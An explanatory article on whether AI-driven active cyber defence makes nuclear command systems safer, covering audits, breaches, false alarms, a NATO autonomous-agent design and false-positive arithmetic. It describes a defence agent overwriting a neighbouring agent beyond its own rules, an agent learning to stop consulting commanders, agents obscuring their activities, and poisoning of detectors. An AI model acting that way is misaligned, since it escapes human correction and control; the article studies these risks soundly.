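# AI in the Cyber Defence of Nuclear Weapon Systems, and the Case Against Delegating Nuclear Decisions to AI

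## Nuclear systems, active cyber defence and the two questions

Nuclear weapon systems run on computers and networks that attackers can break into. Artificial intelligence (AI) might make these systems safer by learning to recognise intruders and acting against them faster than a person could. But AI is also software with weaknesses of its own, and some people who oppose giving AI any role in the decision to use a nuclear weapon cite those weaknesses as a reason.

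The first question is whether AI that detects and responds to intrusions makes nuclear weapon systems safer. The second is whether AI's vulnerability to cyber attack is a good reason never to let it decide on, or carry out, the delivery of a nuclear weapon. A person can consistently answer yes to both or to only one.

### The parts of a nuclear weapon system

The weapon itself is the warhead or bomb, the part that explodes. A ballistic missile, a cruise missile or an aircraft carries it to the target and is called the delivery vehicle. Platforms are the silos, submarines and aircraft from which crews launch. The United States has a "triad" of land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers. In the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the US Department of Defense wrote that most of its nuclear deterrent systems were operating beyond their original design life, with almost no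 room for delay in replacing them.

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, joins these parts together. It consists of the sensors, computers, links, procedures and people that warn of an attack, support the decision and carry orders to the forces. The Department of Defense gives it five functions in the same review:

- detecting an attack, warning of it and working out what kind of attack it is;
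- adapting nuclear plans to the situation;
- holding the conference in which the decision takes shape;
- receiving the president's orders and executing them;
- managing and directing the forces.

Launching weapons is a small part of NC3. Philip Reiner, head of the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, complained in a short talk, *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems*, that conversations about NC3 are always about launching weapons. NC3 includes nuclear delivery decisions, meaning decisions to order, release or direct a nuclear weapon to a target, but it also includes a great deal of more routine activity, such as maintenance, training and the defence of the network itself.

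The boundaries of NC3 are hard to define. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, starts from US doctrine, which separates the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations (nuclear command and control, NC2) from the means of exercising it (NC3). Shanahan, a US Air Force lieutenant general, notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a very large number of other military networks and sensors feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. A list of only the official NC3 systems therefore leaves out machines that can affect what a president sees in a crisis.

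All of this has to ensure that nuclear weapons always work when someone with proper authority orders their use, and that they are never sent to a target without such an order. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, calls this the "always/never rule". Specialists call the "always" part positive control and the "never" part negative control. In the United States, only the president can give the order.

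The two halves of the always/never requirement are in tension. A second code or an extra lock makes unauthorised use harder, but it can also fail when a genuine order comes. A cyber attack can undermine either half. An intruder who disables a link may stop an order from arriving, and one who forges an order that passes every check may set off an unauthorised launch. A forged warning might persuade a president to give an order they would never have given with accurate information. The always/never requirement, read literally, does not cover this case, because the order itself would be genuine. Defenders can also block a genuine order if they cut a link to keep an intruder out.

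Computers matter more to this balance than they used to. Many NC3 components were originally analogue, and Hays writes that replacing them with digital equipment makes them faster and more resilient but also opens new vulnerabilities in cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. The Department of Defense's plans for the next generation of NC3 include both better protection from cyber threats and "advanced decision support technology". The same modernisation that creates more work for network defenders would therefore also bring new software closer to nuclear decisions.

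### Active cyber defence, from mild to strong

Active cyber defence hunts for intruders and acts against them in real time, instead of relying only on passive defences. Passive defences are barriers set up beforehand, such as firewalls, antivirus programs and routine software updates.

The term "active defence" comes from land warfare. *Into the Gray Zone* (2016), a report by a task force at George Washington University's Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, traces it to the US Army of the 1970s. General William DePuy, who had been analysing the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, used it for a mobile defence that wears an attacker down. This defence included counterattacks, but only within the contested area. Definitions still differ on where the contested area ends on a computer network.

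Monitoring is the mildest measure. Software records activity on a network, compares it with a definition of normal activity, and raises an alarm when the two differ enough. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* lists this as "anomaly-based detection". A false positive occurs when the software reports harmless activity as an attack. The Center counts monitoring as passive, which seems fair because nobody has yet acted against anyone, but every stronger measure depends on it.

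A honeypot is a decoy server, separate from the real ones, that attracts intruders so that defenders can watch how they work. Hunting means searching the network for intruders who have already got past the barriers, and evicting them. The task force thought hunting was surprisingly uncommon, given how much it achieves with little risk.

Isolation cuts a machine off from the rest of the network. O'Reilly's *Active Defense* describes the usual sequence, in which the network detects a compromised system, removes it from the trusted zone and alerts the administrators to investigate it, while everything else keeps running. Automatic repair goes further, with software removing the malicious program or closing the weakness without waiting for an engineer. The US definition of "cyberspace defense" published by NIST, the American standards institute, includes restoring a system to a secure configuration,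 though not necessarily automatically. With isolation and repair, the defence starts to change the system it protects. A mistake at this stage may lose somebody in an office an afternoon's work, but in NC3 it could take a sensor or a communications link out of service during a crisis.

In the most far-reaching form of active cyber defence, the defender acts on a machine that belongs to someone else, who may not be the attacker. *Active Cyber Defense Operations* (Herpig, 2021) describes two such cases from 2021. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation obtained a court warrant and remotely removed backdoors that a hacking group had left on privately owned servers in the United States. Police forces from several countries took over the infrastructure behind the Emotet malware and quarantined the malware on victims' machines. Both were external responses. An internal response acts only on the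 defender's own network, and measures ranging from decoys to automatic repair can be internal.

Official definitions differ on whether active cyber defence includes external responses. Lachow, in *Active Cyber Defense*, found no commonly accepted definition. The Pentagon's 2011 definition, reproduced in *Active Cyber Defense A Vision for Real Time Cyber Defense*, describes a real-time capability to "discover, detect, analyze, and mitigate threats and vulnerabilities" but does not specify on whose network this happens. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was stricter. Its programme page for *Active Cyber Defense*, which dates from 2012, confines the work to cyberspace under the Defense Department's control and excludes research into offence. The British government's 2016 definition, in the National Security Archive's glossary, is milder still, covering only measures that make a network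 more robust.

Other definitions are much broader. The Tallinn Manual, an unofficial work on how international law applies to cyber operations, includes pre-emptive or counter operations against the source of an attack, in the wording that The IT Law Wiki reproduces. The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats* reports that, since 1 October 2026, Japanese law has allowed the police and Self-Defence Forces to enter and neutralise hostile servers, with final permission from an independent commission. The task force in Washington took a middle position. Its definition included taking down criminal networks in close cooperation with government but excluded "hacking back". A government that announces active cyber defence for its nuclear networks may therefore mean stronger protection for those networks or readiness to break into foreign computers, and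 other governments cannot tell which from the words alone.

### Three kinds of AI

The term AI covers very different kinds of software. The oldest kind follows rules that people write by hand. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can read and check the rules. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, place missile early-warning systems in this category. These systems use sensor data to identify a missile's launch and path, then pass the result to human operators, who validate it. Mishra and Reiner add that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable.

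To build a trained classifier, engineers give the software many examples instead of writing a rule. A training procedure then adjusts the software's internal numbers until it can sort new cases, such as telling ordinary network traffic from an intrusion. In a large neural network, the learned rule is hard to read. A classifier can pick up patterns that no rule-writer thought of, but it can also fail on inputs unlike its training examples. In an adversarial attack, an attacker crafts inputs or training data to make the classifier give the wrong answer.

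Language-model agents are the most recent kind. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. An agent combines such a model with tools that let it run commands, search records and change settings over many steps towards a goal that a person has described in ordinary words. Reiner warned that these agents have vulnerabilities of their own, including poor coordination with one another and what seems to be a growing ability to obscure their activities. An autonomous defence agent is any software that observes a network, chooses a defensive action and carries it out without approval of each step.

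The breadth of the term "AI" helps to explain a factual disagreement. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly in its NC3 systems. In the same month, Mishra and Reiner wrote that automation and AI had been integral to nuclear weapon systems for decades. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what they count as AI, because Mishra and Reiner include rule-based software and narrow tools in supporting roles, while Shanahan is mostly concerned with newer models. But definitions don't explain all of it. Mishra and Reiner's examples of machine learning include Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 sensors for the North American Aerospace Defense Command, the body that warns of attack on the continent. And the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told the Senate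 in March 2025 of opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which sounds like an intention to integrate it.

### Who has to agree before the system acts

The kind of software does not determine how much a person is involved in each action, since a simple rule can run with nobody present and an elaborate agent can wait for permission at every step. With a human "in the loop", the system cannot take an action until a person approves it. With what is usually called a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. In the weakest arrangement, no person takes part at the time, but people set the limits in advance and read the records later.

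A supervisor's power to interrupt a machine is worth little if the machine finishes before the supervisor understands what it is doing. This matters more when nobody can undo the action. An administrator can reconnect a server that software isolated by mistake, but nobody can call back a ballistic missile. Human approval can also be a weak check because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having grounds to doubt it. Shanahan expects this bias to be worst under time pressure, and a decision to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land, may have to be made within minutes.

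Even the strongest commitment to human control needs interpretation. In a statement that Hays quotes, Strategic Command promises to keep a person in the loop whenever an action is critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision on nuclear use. Read literally, this may well cover a defence agent's decision to isolate a server that carries warning data. Fully automatic isolation would then break the promise on the machines where an intruder could do the most harm.

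### Where the two questions meet

An AI system that defends a network can block traffic and isolate or repair machines, while one with power over a nuclear delivery decision could start a nuclear war. The standard of evidence must therefore be much higher for the nuclear decision. Test results that justify letting software quarantine a server are far from sufficient to justify letting it release a weapon. Conversely, a weakness serious enough to keep AI out of the launch decision may be tolerable in network defence if people can find and correct the system's mistakes.

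But the two systems can share data, machines and weaknesses, so AI without any authority to launch can still influence whether a launch happens. Both may draw on the same sensors, or run on the same underlying model, in which case the same trick could fool both. A defence agent also needs wide permissions to be useful, and an attacker who gained control of it would inherit them, which might put the data leaders rely on within reach. Reiner distinguishes the danger of a larger digital attack surface from the risk posed by the AI itself. Shanahan worries about errors that spread from one connected system to the next, and about leaders who do not know that AI has shaped the information they see.

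It is hard to tell from public sources how often any of this happens. Governments keep the layout, faults and defences of NC3 secret because publishing them would help an attacker. Hays describes the American system as one of the least understood in national defence, even though more is public about it than about most others. According to Shanahan, few studies assess the full range of systems that bear on nuclear decisions, and no current simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis.

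There are few public tests of AI defenders on nuclear equipment, so most of the evidence has to come from simulated networks, laboratory testbeds and the systems of ordinary organisations. These results apply to NC3 only to the extent that it resembles the systems tested. Its older equipment may behave differently from anything in the test, and its attacker is more likely to be a state with years to prepare. A false positive may also do far more harm than it would in a company.

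## What audits, breaches and false alarms show about nuclear systems

Governments do not publish the results of cyber tests on their nuclear command networks. The public record is mostly American and mainly covers the systems around those networks: the US military's general computer networks, weapons still under development, and the agency that builds US warheads. It also includes a few break-ins, a serious equipment failure at a missile base and several false warnings of nuclear attack.

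### Tests of military networks and weapons

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) was an early official warning. The board advises the US defence secretary, and its task force spent 18 months studying whether military networks would keep working under attack. It finished gathering information in August 2012. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the report found that the United States "cannot be confident" that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated and well-resourced opponent. The Pentagon and its contractors had also lost a great deal of design information about their systems. The Christian Science Monitor's *Flimsy cybersecurity for US military is 'magnet to US opponents'* reports that part of the evidence came from exercises in which "red teams", testers who play the attacker, attacked military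 networks.

The National Interest's *A Cyber-Survivable Military* (2013) explained that the task force wanted nuclear forces and some conventional forces to be able to survive a cyber attack by a state such as China or Russia. Four years later, that work was far from finished. James Miller, who co-chaired another of the board's task forces, told the Senate that nuclear and other strike systems had to function even after the most advanced cyber attack, and that this was "not a simple task". Federal News Network reported that his group also advised against making new nuclear weapon systems "networked by default".

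The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined weapons in more detail in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Its auditors read the military's reports on cyber tests from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials from nine large weapons programmes. Nearly every weapon tested during development had a weakness that could stop it from doing its job. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. Another team could see the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system.

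The results on detection are the most relevant to active cyber defence. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another made no attempt to hide, and the defenders still missed it. Several teams left traces in the activity logs, but nobody read them. When testers forced one system to restart, its operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal. On another system, the detection software correctly identified the intruders, but the operators had stopped paying attention to its indicator because it was always "red".

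AI might have helped with some of this, because software can check every log equally thoroughly. But a detector that raised still more alarms would not have helped on the system that was always red. Detection was also not always enough. In one test, the operators spotted the testers and tried to block them, but the testers easily got round the block. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore the system.

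Defending these weapons carries its own risks. Even a basic scan of what was on some systems made parts of them shut down, and the testers had to stop one test for safety reasons. An autonomous defence agent that probes or isolates machines would have to work safely on equipment that fragile. Repairs are slow for a similar reason. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install software fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing a fix could take months, since a bad one could be catastrophic on an aircraft or missile. Less excusably, one programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 weaknesses found by an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same weaknesses to take control again.

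Some programme officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because testers had more information and access than an enemy would. The test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that real attackers do not share the testers' limits on time and money. For a nuclear system, whose likely attacker is a state with years to prepare, the reply seems stronger than the objection. Most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The testers also tended to imitate attackers of low to moderate skill.

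It is less clear how far the results apply to nuclear weapons. GAO withheld the names of the weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were nuclear. Engineers may also have fixed some weaknesses before the weapons entered service.

The Defense Department had begun to respond before the audit appeared. From 2014 it issued or updated at least 15 policies and guidance documents, and it started applying its long-standing security rules for office networks to weapons. Congress told the department to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of each weapon system by the end of 2019. In 2018 the auditors thought it too early to say whether any of this had made weapons safer. In a 2021 follow-up, they found more testing and better access to experts, but three of the five programmes they reviewed had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements.

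### The agency that builds the warheads

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, designs, builds and maintains American warheads but does not command nuclear forces. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) used six basic practices, such as assigning responsibilities, keeping a strategy and monitoring risks continuously, to assess how NNSA and its seven site contractors managed cyber risk. Because the auditors did not try to break in, their results indicate how well NNSA had organised its defences but provide little evidence of how easily an attacker could get past them.

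The auditors looked at three kinds of equipment:

- On ordinary computers, including those that engineers use to design weapons, NNSA fully followed four of the six practices and its contractors three.
- On operational technology, meaning manufacturing machines and building controls with software inside them, NNSA fully followed none.
- On "nuclear weapons IT", meaning information technology inside weapons or in contact with them, NNSA followed most of the practices but had no strategy for the cyber risks particular to weapons.

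Oversight of subcontractors was also patchy. Three of the seven contractors did not believe they were responsible for checking their subcontractors' cybersecurity, although NNSA's directive required it.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) found that NNSA was still at an early stage of listing its equipment and assessing the risk to each item. NNSA estimated that its sites might have hundreds of thousands of operational technology systems. It had no estimate for nuclear weapons IT, although officials believed the number was smaller. The officials also said that current weapons are old and so generally contain little IT at risk. Newer weapons, due to enter the stockpile after 2030, may contain more.

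NNSA accepted all nine of the 2022 recommendations but was slow to act on them. By mid-2024 GAO had closed three, including the one calling for a weapons strategy, which NNSA had completed in September 2023. The other six depended at least partly on a revised internal directive, whose target date slipped from April 2023 to the end of 2024. NNSA has probably now carried out all nine. The Department of Energy's *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting* lists the recommendations to the department that GAO still considered open on 1 October 2025, and none is from the 2022 audit. GAO had closed none of the department's recommendations as unimplemented during the preceding fiscal year. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a July 2026 letter from its acting head to the energy secretary, identifies three areas for urgent attention, and NNSA's cybersecurity is not one of them.

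A completed recommendation often means that a missing strategy or instruction now exists, but staff may not follow it, and the department's own inspectors have kept finding problems. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2025) found that programmes and sites had closed only 19 of 63 recommendations from the previous year, and it issued 79 new ones. The Office's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026) covers fiscal year 2025, and 13 of its 33 findings were repeats. Some concerned people with access to systems they did not need. These inspections covered the whole department but only its unclassified systems, so they are evidence about how the organisation handles known weaknesses and only very indirect evidence about weapons.

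### Break-ins and the limits of isolation

Intruders have reached unclassified networks in the nuclear weapons complex more than once. In December 2020 the Energy Department disclosed that the attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, had reached the department's business networks. It said the attack had not affected the essential national security functions of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

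In July 2025 attackers broke into many organisations, including NNSA, through flaws in the version of Microsoft's SharePoint document-sharing software that organisations run on their own servers. Microsoft attributed much of the activity to Chinese groups; the Chinese government denied involvement. The Energy Department said the attack had affected very few of its systems, partly because it relied mostly on Microsoft's cloud services. Press reports at the time said officials knew of no theft of classified information.

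In October 2025, Cynthia Brumfield reported in the trade publication CSO that a foreign attacker had used SharePoint flaws to get into the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. Her source had taken part in the response that August. The intrusion was on the plant's business side, and it is not publicly known whether the attacker could have moved on to the production equipment.

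These were all intrusions into business networks, which handle email, documents and administration. Nobody has publicly reported that the intruders reached a weapon or a command network. Such a break-in could still help an attacker prepare a more serious attack, for instance by revealing who maintains a system or which company supplies its parts.

Operators usually protect more sensitive networks by keeping them physically separate from the internet, an arrangement called an air gap. Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and got past the air gap around its control system. Someone probably carried the software inside on a portable storage device, knowingly or not. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while the operators' displays showed normal readings. Outside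 analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges.

Stuxnet shows that an attacker can damage a nuclear facility that is cut off from the internet, while its staff see nothing wrong. Its target, Natanz, was a fuel plant with no part in commanding nuclear forces, so the attack is not evidence that anyone has broken into NC3. GAO found that some American weapons officials were reassured because their systems typically had no direct internet connection, but it pointed out that an attack could also arrive through radio or radar receivers. Engineers can restrict such connections in NC3 but can't remove them all, because a command network needs some to function.

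Controlling such a network is much harder than getting into it. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that the difficulties of gaining remote access to NC3 and covert control over it "cannot be overstated". An attacker would need long reconnaissance and experts on the target's particular systems, and its commanders would want rehearsals before relying on the operation. They would also need to predict how the target's staff would react when parts of their network stopped working, since well-drilled staff may switch to a backup. During the operation, the attacker would have to keep receiving reports from inside the network and sending new instructions without anyone noticing.

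Stuxnet took years of preparation and a great deal of intelligence work, and Lindsay expects an attack on the command system of a working nuclear force to be harder still. He thinks other nuclear powers are the most likely to try it, because an attacker would want its own deterrent in case the operation failed or was discovered. He wrote this in 2019, and AI models have since become better at cyber attacks, which may have made some of these steps easier.

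Lindsay's argument is reassuring about a stranger secretly taking over a nuclear arsenal, but less so about lesser intrusions. Hackers make mistakes, which could have unintended effects in a complicated warning or command system. A defender who finds an intruder also cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to gather information or to disable the network before a war, a problem Lindsay calls the "cybersecurity dilemma". In a crisis, the defender might assume the worst. An AI system that finds more intruders would improve security, but it could also give leaders more alarming discoveries to interpret.

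Public sources don't show how often attacks on nuclear networks succeed. Calculating that would require the number of attempts and the number of successes, and governments publish neither. They may not even know how many attacks have succeeded, because the best intrusions go unnoticed. The audits don't provide a success rate either, because they examined unclassified networks, management practices and unfinished weapons, in some cases more than a decade ago. Today's classified networks could be much better protected or could share many of the same faults.

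### Equipment faults and false alarms

No attacker caused the best-documented failures inside nuclear command and warning systems. On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, about a ninth of the American land-based force, for most of an hour. The Air Force traced the problem to a badly seated circuit card in a computer at a launch control centre and found no sign of an attack. Officials said an airborne command post could still have launched the missiles if the president had ordered it.

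Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, gave a more worrying account in *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*, a 2017 New York Times article. He wrote that President Obama ordered a wider search for similar weaknesses, and that investigators found internet connections to the silos that hackers could have used to shut down the missiles' guidance systems. Blair relied on officials who took part in the search, and the details remain secret.

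The outage is evidence about the reliability of a real nuclear command network, not its resistance to attack. It still matters for automated defence because a loose card and an intruder can look much the same to the crew. Software that mistook the fault for an intrusion and isolated more machines might have made the outage longer.

Other faults have produced false warnings of attack. On 9 November 1979, a massive Soviet missile attack appeared on screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The cause was a training scenario, often described as a training tape, that had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the data directly from satellites and radars, saw no sign of a launch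 and ended the alert within minutes. NORAD later set up a separate testing site to make it harder for a simulated attack to enter the live system.

A computer chip worth less than a dollar caused the next alarm. Early on 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles approaching from Soviet submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing without any pattern and differed between command posts, and the warning sensors had detected nothing, so officers concluded that the attack was not real. The alarm recurred three days later. Engineers then found the failed chip in the equipment that passed warnings from NORAD to the other command posts. This equipment constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had been replacing some of the zeros with twos. The messages lacked a basic check that would have exposed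 the corruption, and NORAD later added one.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. Ground radars also detected no missiles, although they could not have done so until several minutes after launch. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rockets.

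Petrov's judgement kept a false alarm from being reported up the chain of command as a real attack at a tense time in the Cold War, less than a month after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. Popular accounts often overstate his role by crediting him with preventing a nuclear war single-handed. His job was to report what the system had detected, and he had no authority to launch anything. Officers above him would also have had a chance to question a warning. Much of the detailed story comes from Petrov himself.

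Officers resolved the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 mainly by comparing the warning with an independent source. Software could make the same comparison if someone had thought to program it and the second source was sound, but a capable attacker might try to corrupt both sources. Petrov asked whether the reported attack made sense as something the United States would do, a judgement that would have been harder to specify in advance. Opponents of letting machines decide on nuclear launches often cite him for this reason.

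People also helped cause some of these failures by letting exercise data into a live system and by sending warning messages without proper error checks. We cannot tell from these three cases how reliably people catch such errors, because the cases are famous partly because they ended well, and a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to record it.

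## How AI-based active defence works, and what analysis predicts for nuclear networks

The American audits found activity logs that nobody read and an intrusion alarm that operators ignored because it was always on. Software that reads every log and acts on what it finds might fix both problems. Predictions of how it would perform on nuclear command networks have to start from published designs, some arithmetic and the ways these networks differ from ordinary ones.

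### One intrusion, step by step

From 2016 to 2019, the NATO research group IST-152 studied what an autonomous defence agent would need. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) presents the result as a reference architecture, a general plan of the software's functions and how they fit together. The main functions are sensing, planning, acting, cooperating with other agents, and learning. The group knew of no existing agent that could do all of these.

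One of the group's examples is an attack on a parked military vehicle. An attacker has infected the mechanics' maintenance computer, and when they plug it in, malicious software (malware) crosses to the vehicle's driving controls. A defence agent runs on those controls, and others run on the radios and on the battle management system, which handles information about the mission. The agent on the driving controls records file transfers, changes to settings and who has access. Nothing looks wrong yet, because routine maintenance involves the same activity.

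To recognise an intruder, the agent needs a model of normal behaviour. The NATO design stores patterns of healthy and faulty operation and compares the current state with them. A typical anomaly detector learns from past records which events are common, then scores each new event by how unlikely it is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers can also give the software descriptions of known attacks to match. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that matching is precise for known attacks but misses new ones, which anomaly detection can catch, though with more false alarms.

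Once the mechanics have unplugged their computer, the malware starts searching the vehicle's network for the battle management system. Driving controls do not normally run such searches, so their agent raises an alarm and alerts the others. The vehicle also notifies its command centre. The malware still reaches the battle management system and changes a settings file. The agent on that system detects the change and finds no scheduled maintenance or authorised access that would explain it.

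The agent then chooses a response. Its planning function proposes several, and a separate function ranks them by cost, speed and risk and removes steps that do not fit the agent's goals or constraints. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, adds that an agent with no time for this may have to use simple fixed rules. Each agent is also supposed to keep checking that its actions worked and to change the plan if they did not. In the example, the agent on the radios has already been warned and refuses any change to the radios' settings without special permission, which stops the malware from spreading further. The agents isolate their systems and start automatic diagnosis and recovery. The maintenance team finds the malware and works out how it probably got in.

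A second example from the same group shows an agent deceiving an intruder over 28 seconds, although the timings are only illustrative. The agent detects suspicious activity on its device within a fraction of a second and requests instructions from its command centre. It gets no reply, so it contacts two neighbouring agents, which don't respond either. After 12 seconds it diverts the suspected malware into a honeypot, because its confidence in the detection is too low to justify destroying the malware. One neighbour then sends a late reply with an invalid digital signature. The agent concludes that an attacker has taken over that neighbour, quarantines it and overwrites it with a copy of itself.

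The ending is worrying for a nuclear network because an invalid signature can also come from a fault, such as the badly seated circuit card that cut off contact with 50 missiles in 2010. An agent that treated every such fault as a sign of compromise could overwrite healthy software. The ending also seems to conflict with the group's own rule that an agent may take destructive action only on the computer where it resides.

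Learning brings further choices. The group describes a small demonstration agent that mostly runs decoy servers and learns by trying to increase this score:

score = a × (attacks on decoys ÷ attacks on real servers) + b × (resources freed ÷ total resources) + c × (justified calls for help ÷ false calls for help)

The designers choose a, b and c to set how much each part counts. The formula has no penalty for blocking legitimate traffic. That is reasonable for software that runs decoys, but an agent with the power to cut links in NC3 would need one. Someone would then have to decide how serious a blocked launch order is compared with a missed intruder. Learning can also weaken human control by accident. The group warns that an agent whose messages often go unanswered might learn to stop consulting its commanders.

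### The case for letting software act

Advocates of autonomous defence argue that human defenders are too slow and too few. Kott writes that some attacks require a response within seconds or less, and that the number of systems needing protection is growing faster than the supply of experts. Sophisticated malware may also cut or falsify the link to a remote monitoring centre, so the local software has to work without outside help. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Théron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) applies this argument to systems that must almost never fail and that human operators cannot easily reach.

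The volume of data is another reason to use AI. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) estimated that an office with a few tens of workstations could produce a million activity records a day. No person can read that many. *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (Johnson and Krabill, 2020) suggests that AI could spot unusual activity and correct errors in military systems faster than people can.

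Some parts of a nuclear force fit this description well. A submarine on patrol avoids transmitting and is unlikely to have a team of cyber specialists aboard. A headquarters staffed day and night fits it less well.

The argument from speed is also stronger for some attacks than for others. In the GAO audit, one team of testers worked inside a weapon system for weeks without anyone noticing. Software that could only read the logs and alert a person within a day would have caught them much sooner. The power to act matters more against an attack that does its damage within minutes, such as malware that an enemy planted long ago and triggers at the start of a war.

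### Why most alarms are false

Hostile events are so rare compared with ordinary ones that even a very accurate detector can be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Axelsson illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick. People tend to overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

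The share of alarms that are genuine is called precision. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) gives the standard formula for it:

precision = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here d is the share of hostile events that the software detects, f is the share of harmless events that it wrongly reports, and p is the share of all events that are hostile.

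If a hypothetical network had 100 million events a day, of which 10 were hostile, software that detected nearly all of the hostile events and wrongly reported only 0.01% of the harmless ones would still produce about 10,000 false alarms a day alongside 10 genuine ones, a precision of 0.1%. The number of events is plausible because the testbed in the same paper, built for industrial control networks, handled 340 network flows a second, or about 29 million a day.

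The table shows what happens if engineers reduce the false-positive rate while everything else stays the same. In the last column, one in every 1,000 false alarms leads the software to cut off the same communications relay for five minutes.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Average time the relay is down each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 50 minutes |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 1% | 5 minutes |
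| 0.0001% | 100 | 9% | 30 seconds |
| 0.00001% | 10 | 50% | 3 seconds |

Detecting more attacks would hardly help, since the software already finds nearly all of them. Axelsson reached the same conclusion with different numbers. He assumed a million records a day, with two intrusions affecting ten records each. If the software wrongly reported 1 harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be genuine with perfect detection, and 58% if it detected only 70% of hostile records. If it wrongly reported 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine, even with perfect detection. He expected staff to start ignoring the alarms long before that point.

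His inputs were assumptions, but later measurements suggest that the problem is real. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues collected data from a working security operations centre, where an organisation's analysts handle alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that they found 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% came from real attacks and 27% from failed attempts. In another 49%, the software had correctly matched a suspicious pattern, but the activity had a legitimate business explanation.

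Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, in *99% False Positives*, heard much the same from security practitioners, who attributed most of their false positives to alarms that fired correctly on legitimate behaviour. A better classifier cannot solve this by itself if the data it receives lacks the information needed to recognise that behaviour as legitimate. In the vehicle example, the agent needed the maintenance schedule to determine that nobody should have been changing settings. An agent in NC3 would need information on every exercise, repair and change of shift.

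One badly configured machine might cause thousands of the 10,000 alarms in the invented example, and software can group related alarms so that an analyst sees a single incident. Staff can also add an exception to a rule that keeps producing false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* points out that this changes the rule permanently, whereas sorting the alarms leaves it intact. On a network that faces a patient state attacker, each exception might let an intruder go unnoticed.

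### When a false alarm cuts a link

Fifty minutes a day is about 3.5% of the time. If the relay were the only route for a launch order, and the order came at a random moment, the defence itself would have about a 3.5% chance of blocking it. This would be a serious breach of the "always" half of the always/never requirement, with no enemy involved. Kott and colleagues warn more generally that a false positive in a military network could block a communication essential to the mission.

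A second relay would help a great deal if the two failed independently, because both would then be down only about 0.12% of the time. But they might well fail together. If the same software protects both relays, an unusual message could make it isolate both. False alarms might also cluster in a crisis, when an order is most likely to come, because forces disperse and staff send messages they rarely send in peacetime.

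The "never" half is harder to quantify. Removing an intruder who could forge an order or a warning protects it. But cutting off a working sensor could endanger it, because officers resolved the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 largely by checking a second source of data. A sudden loss of warning data might also look like the start of an attack.

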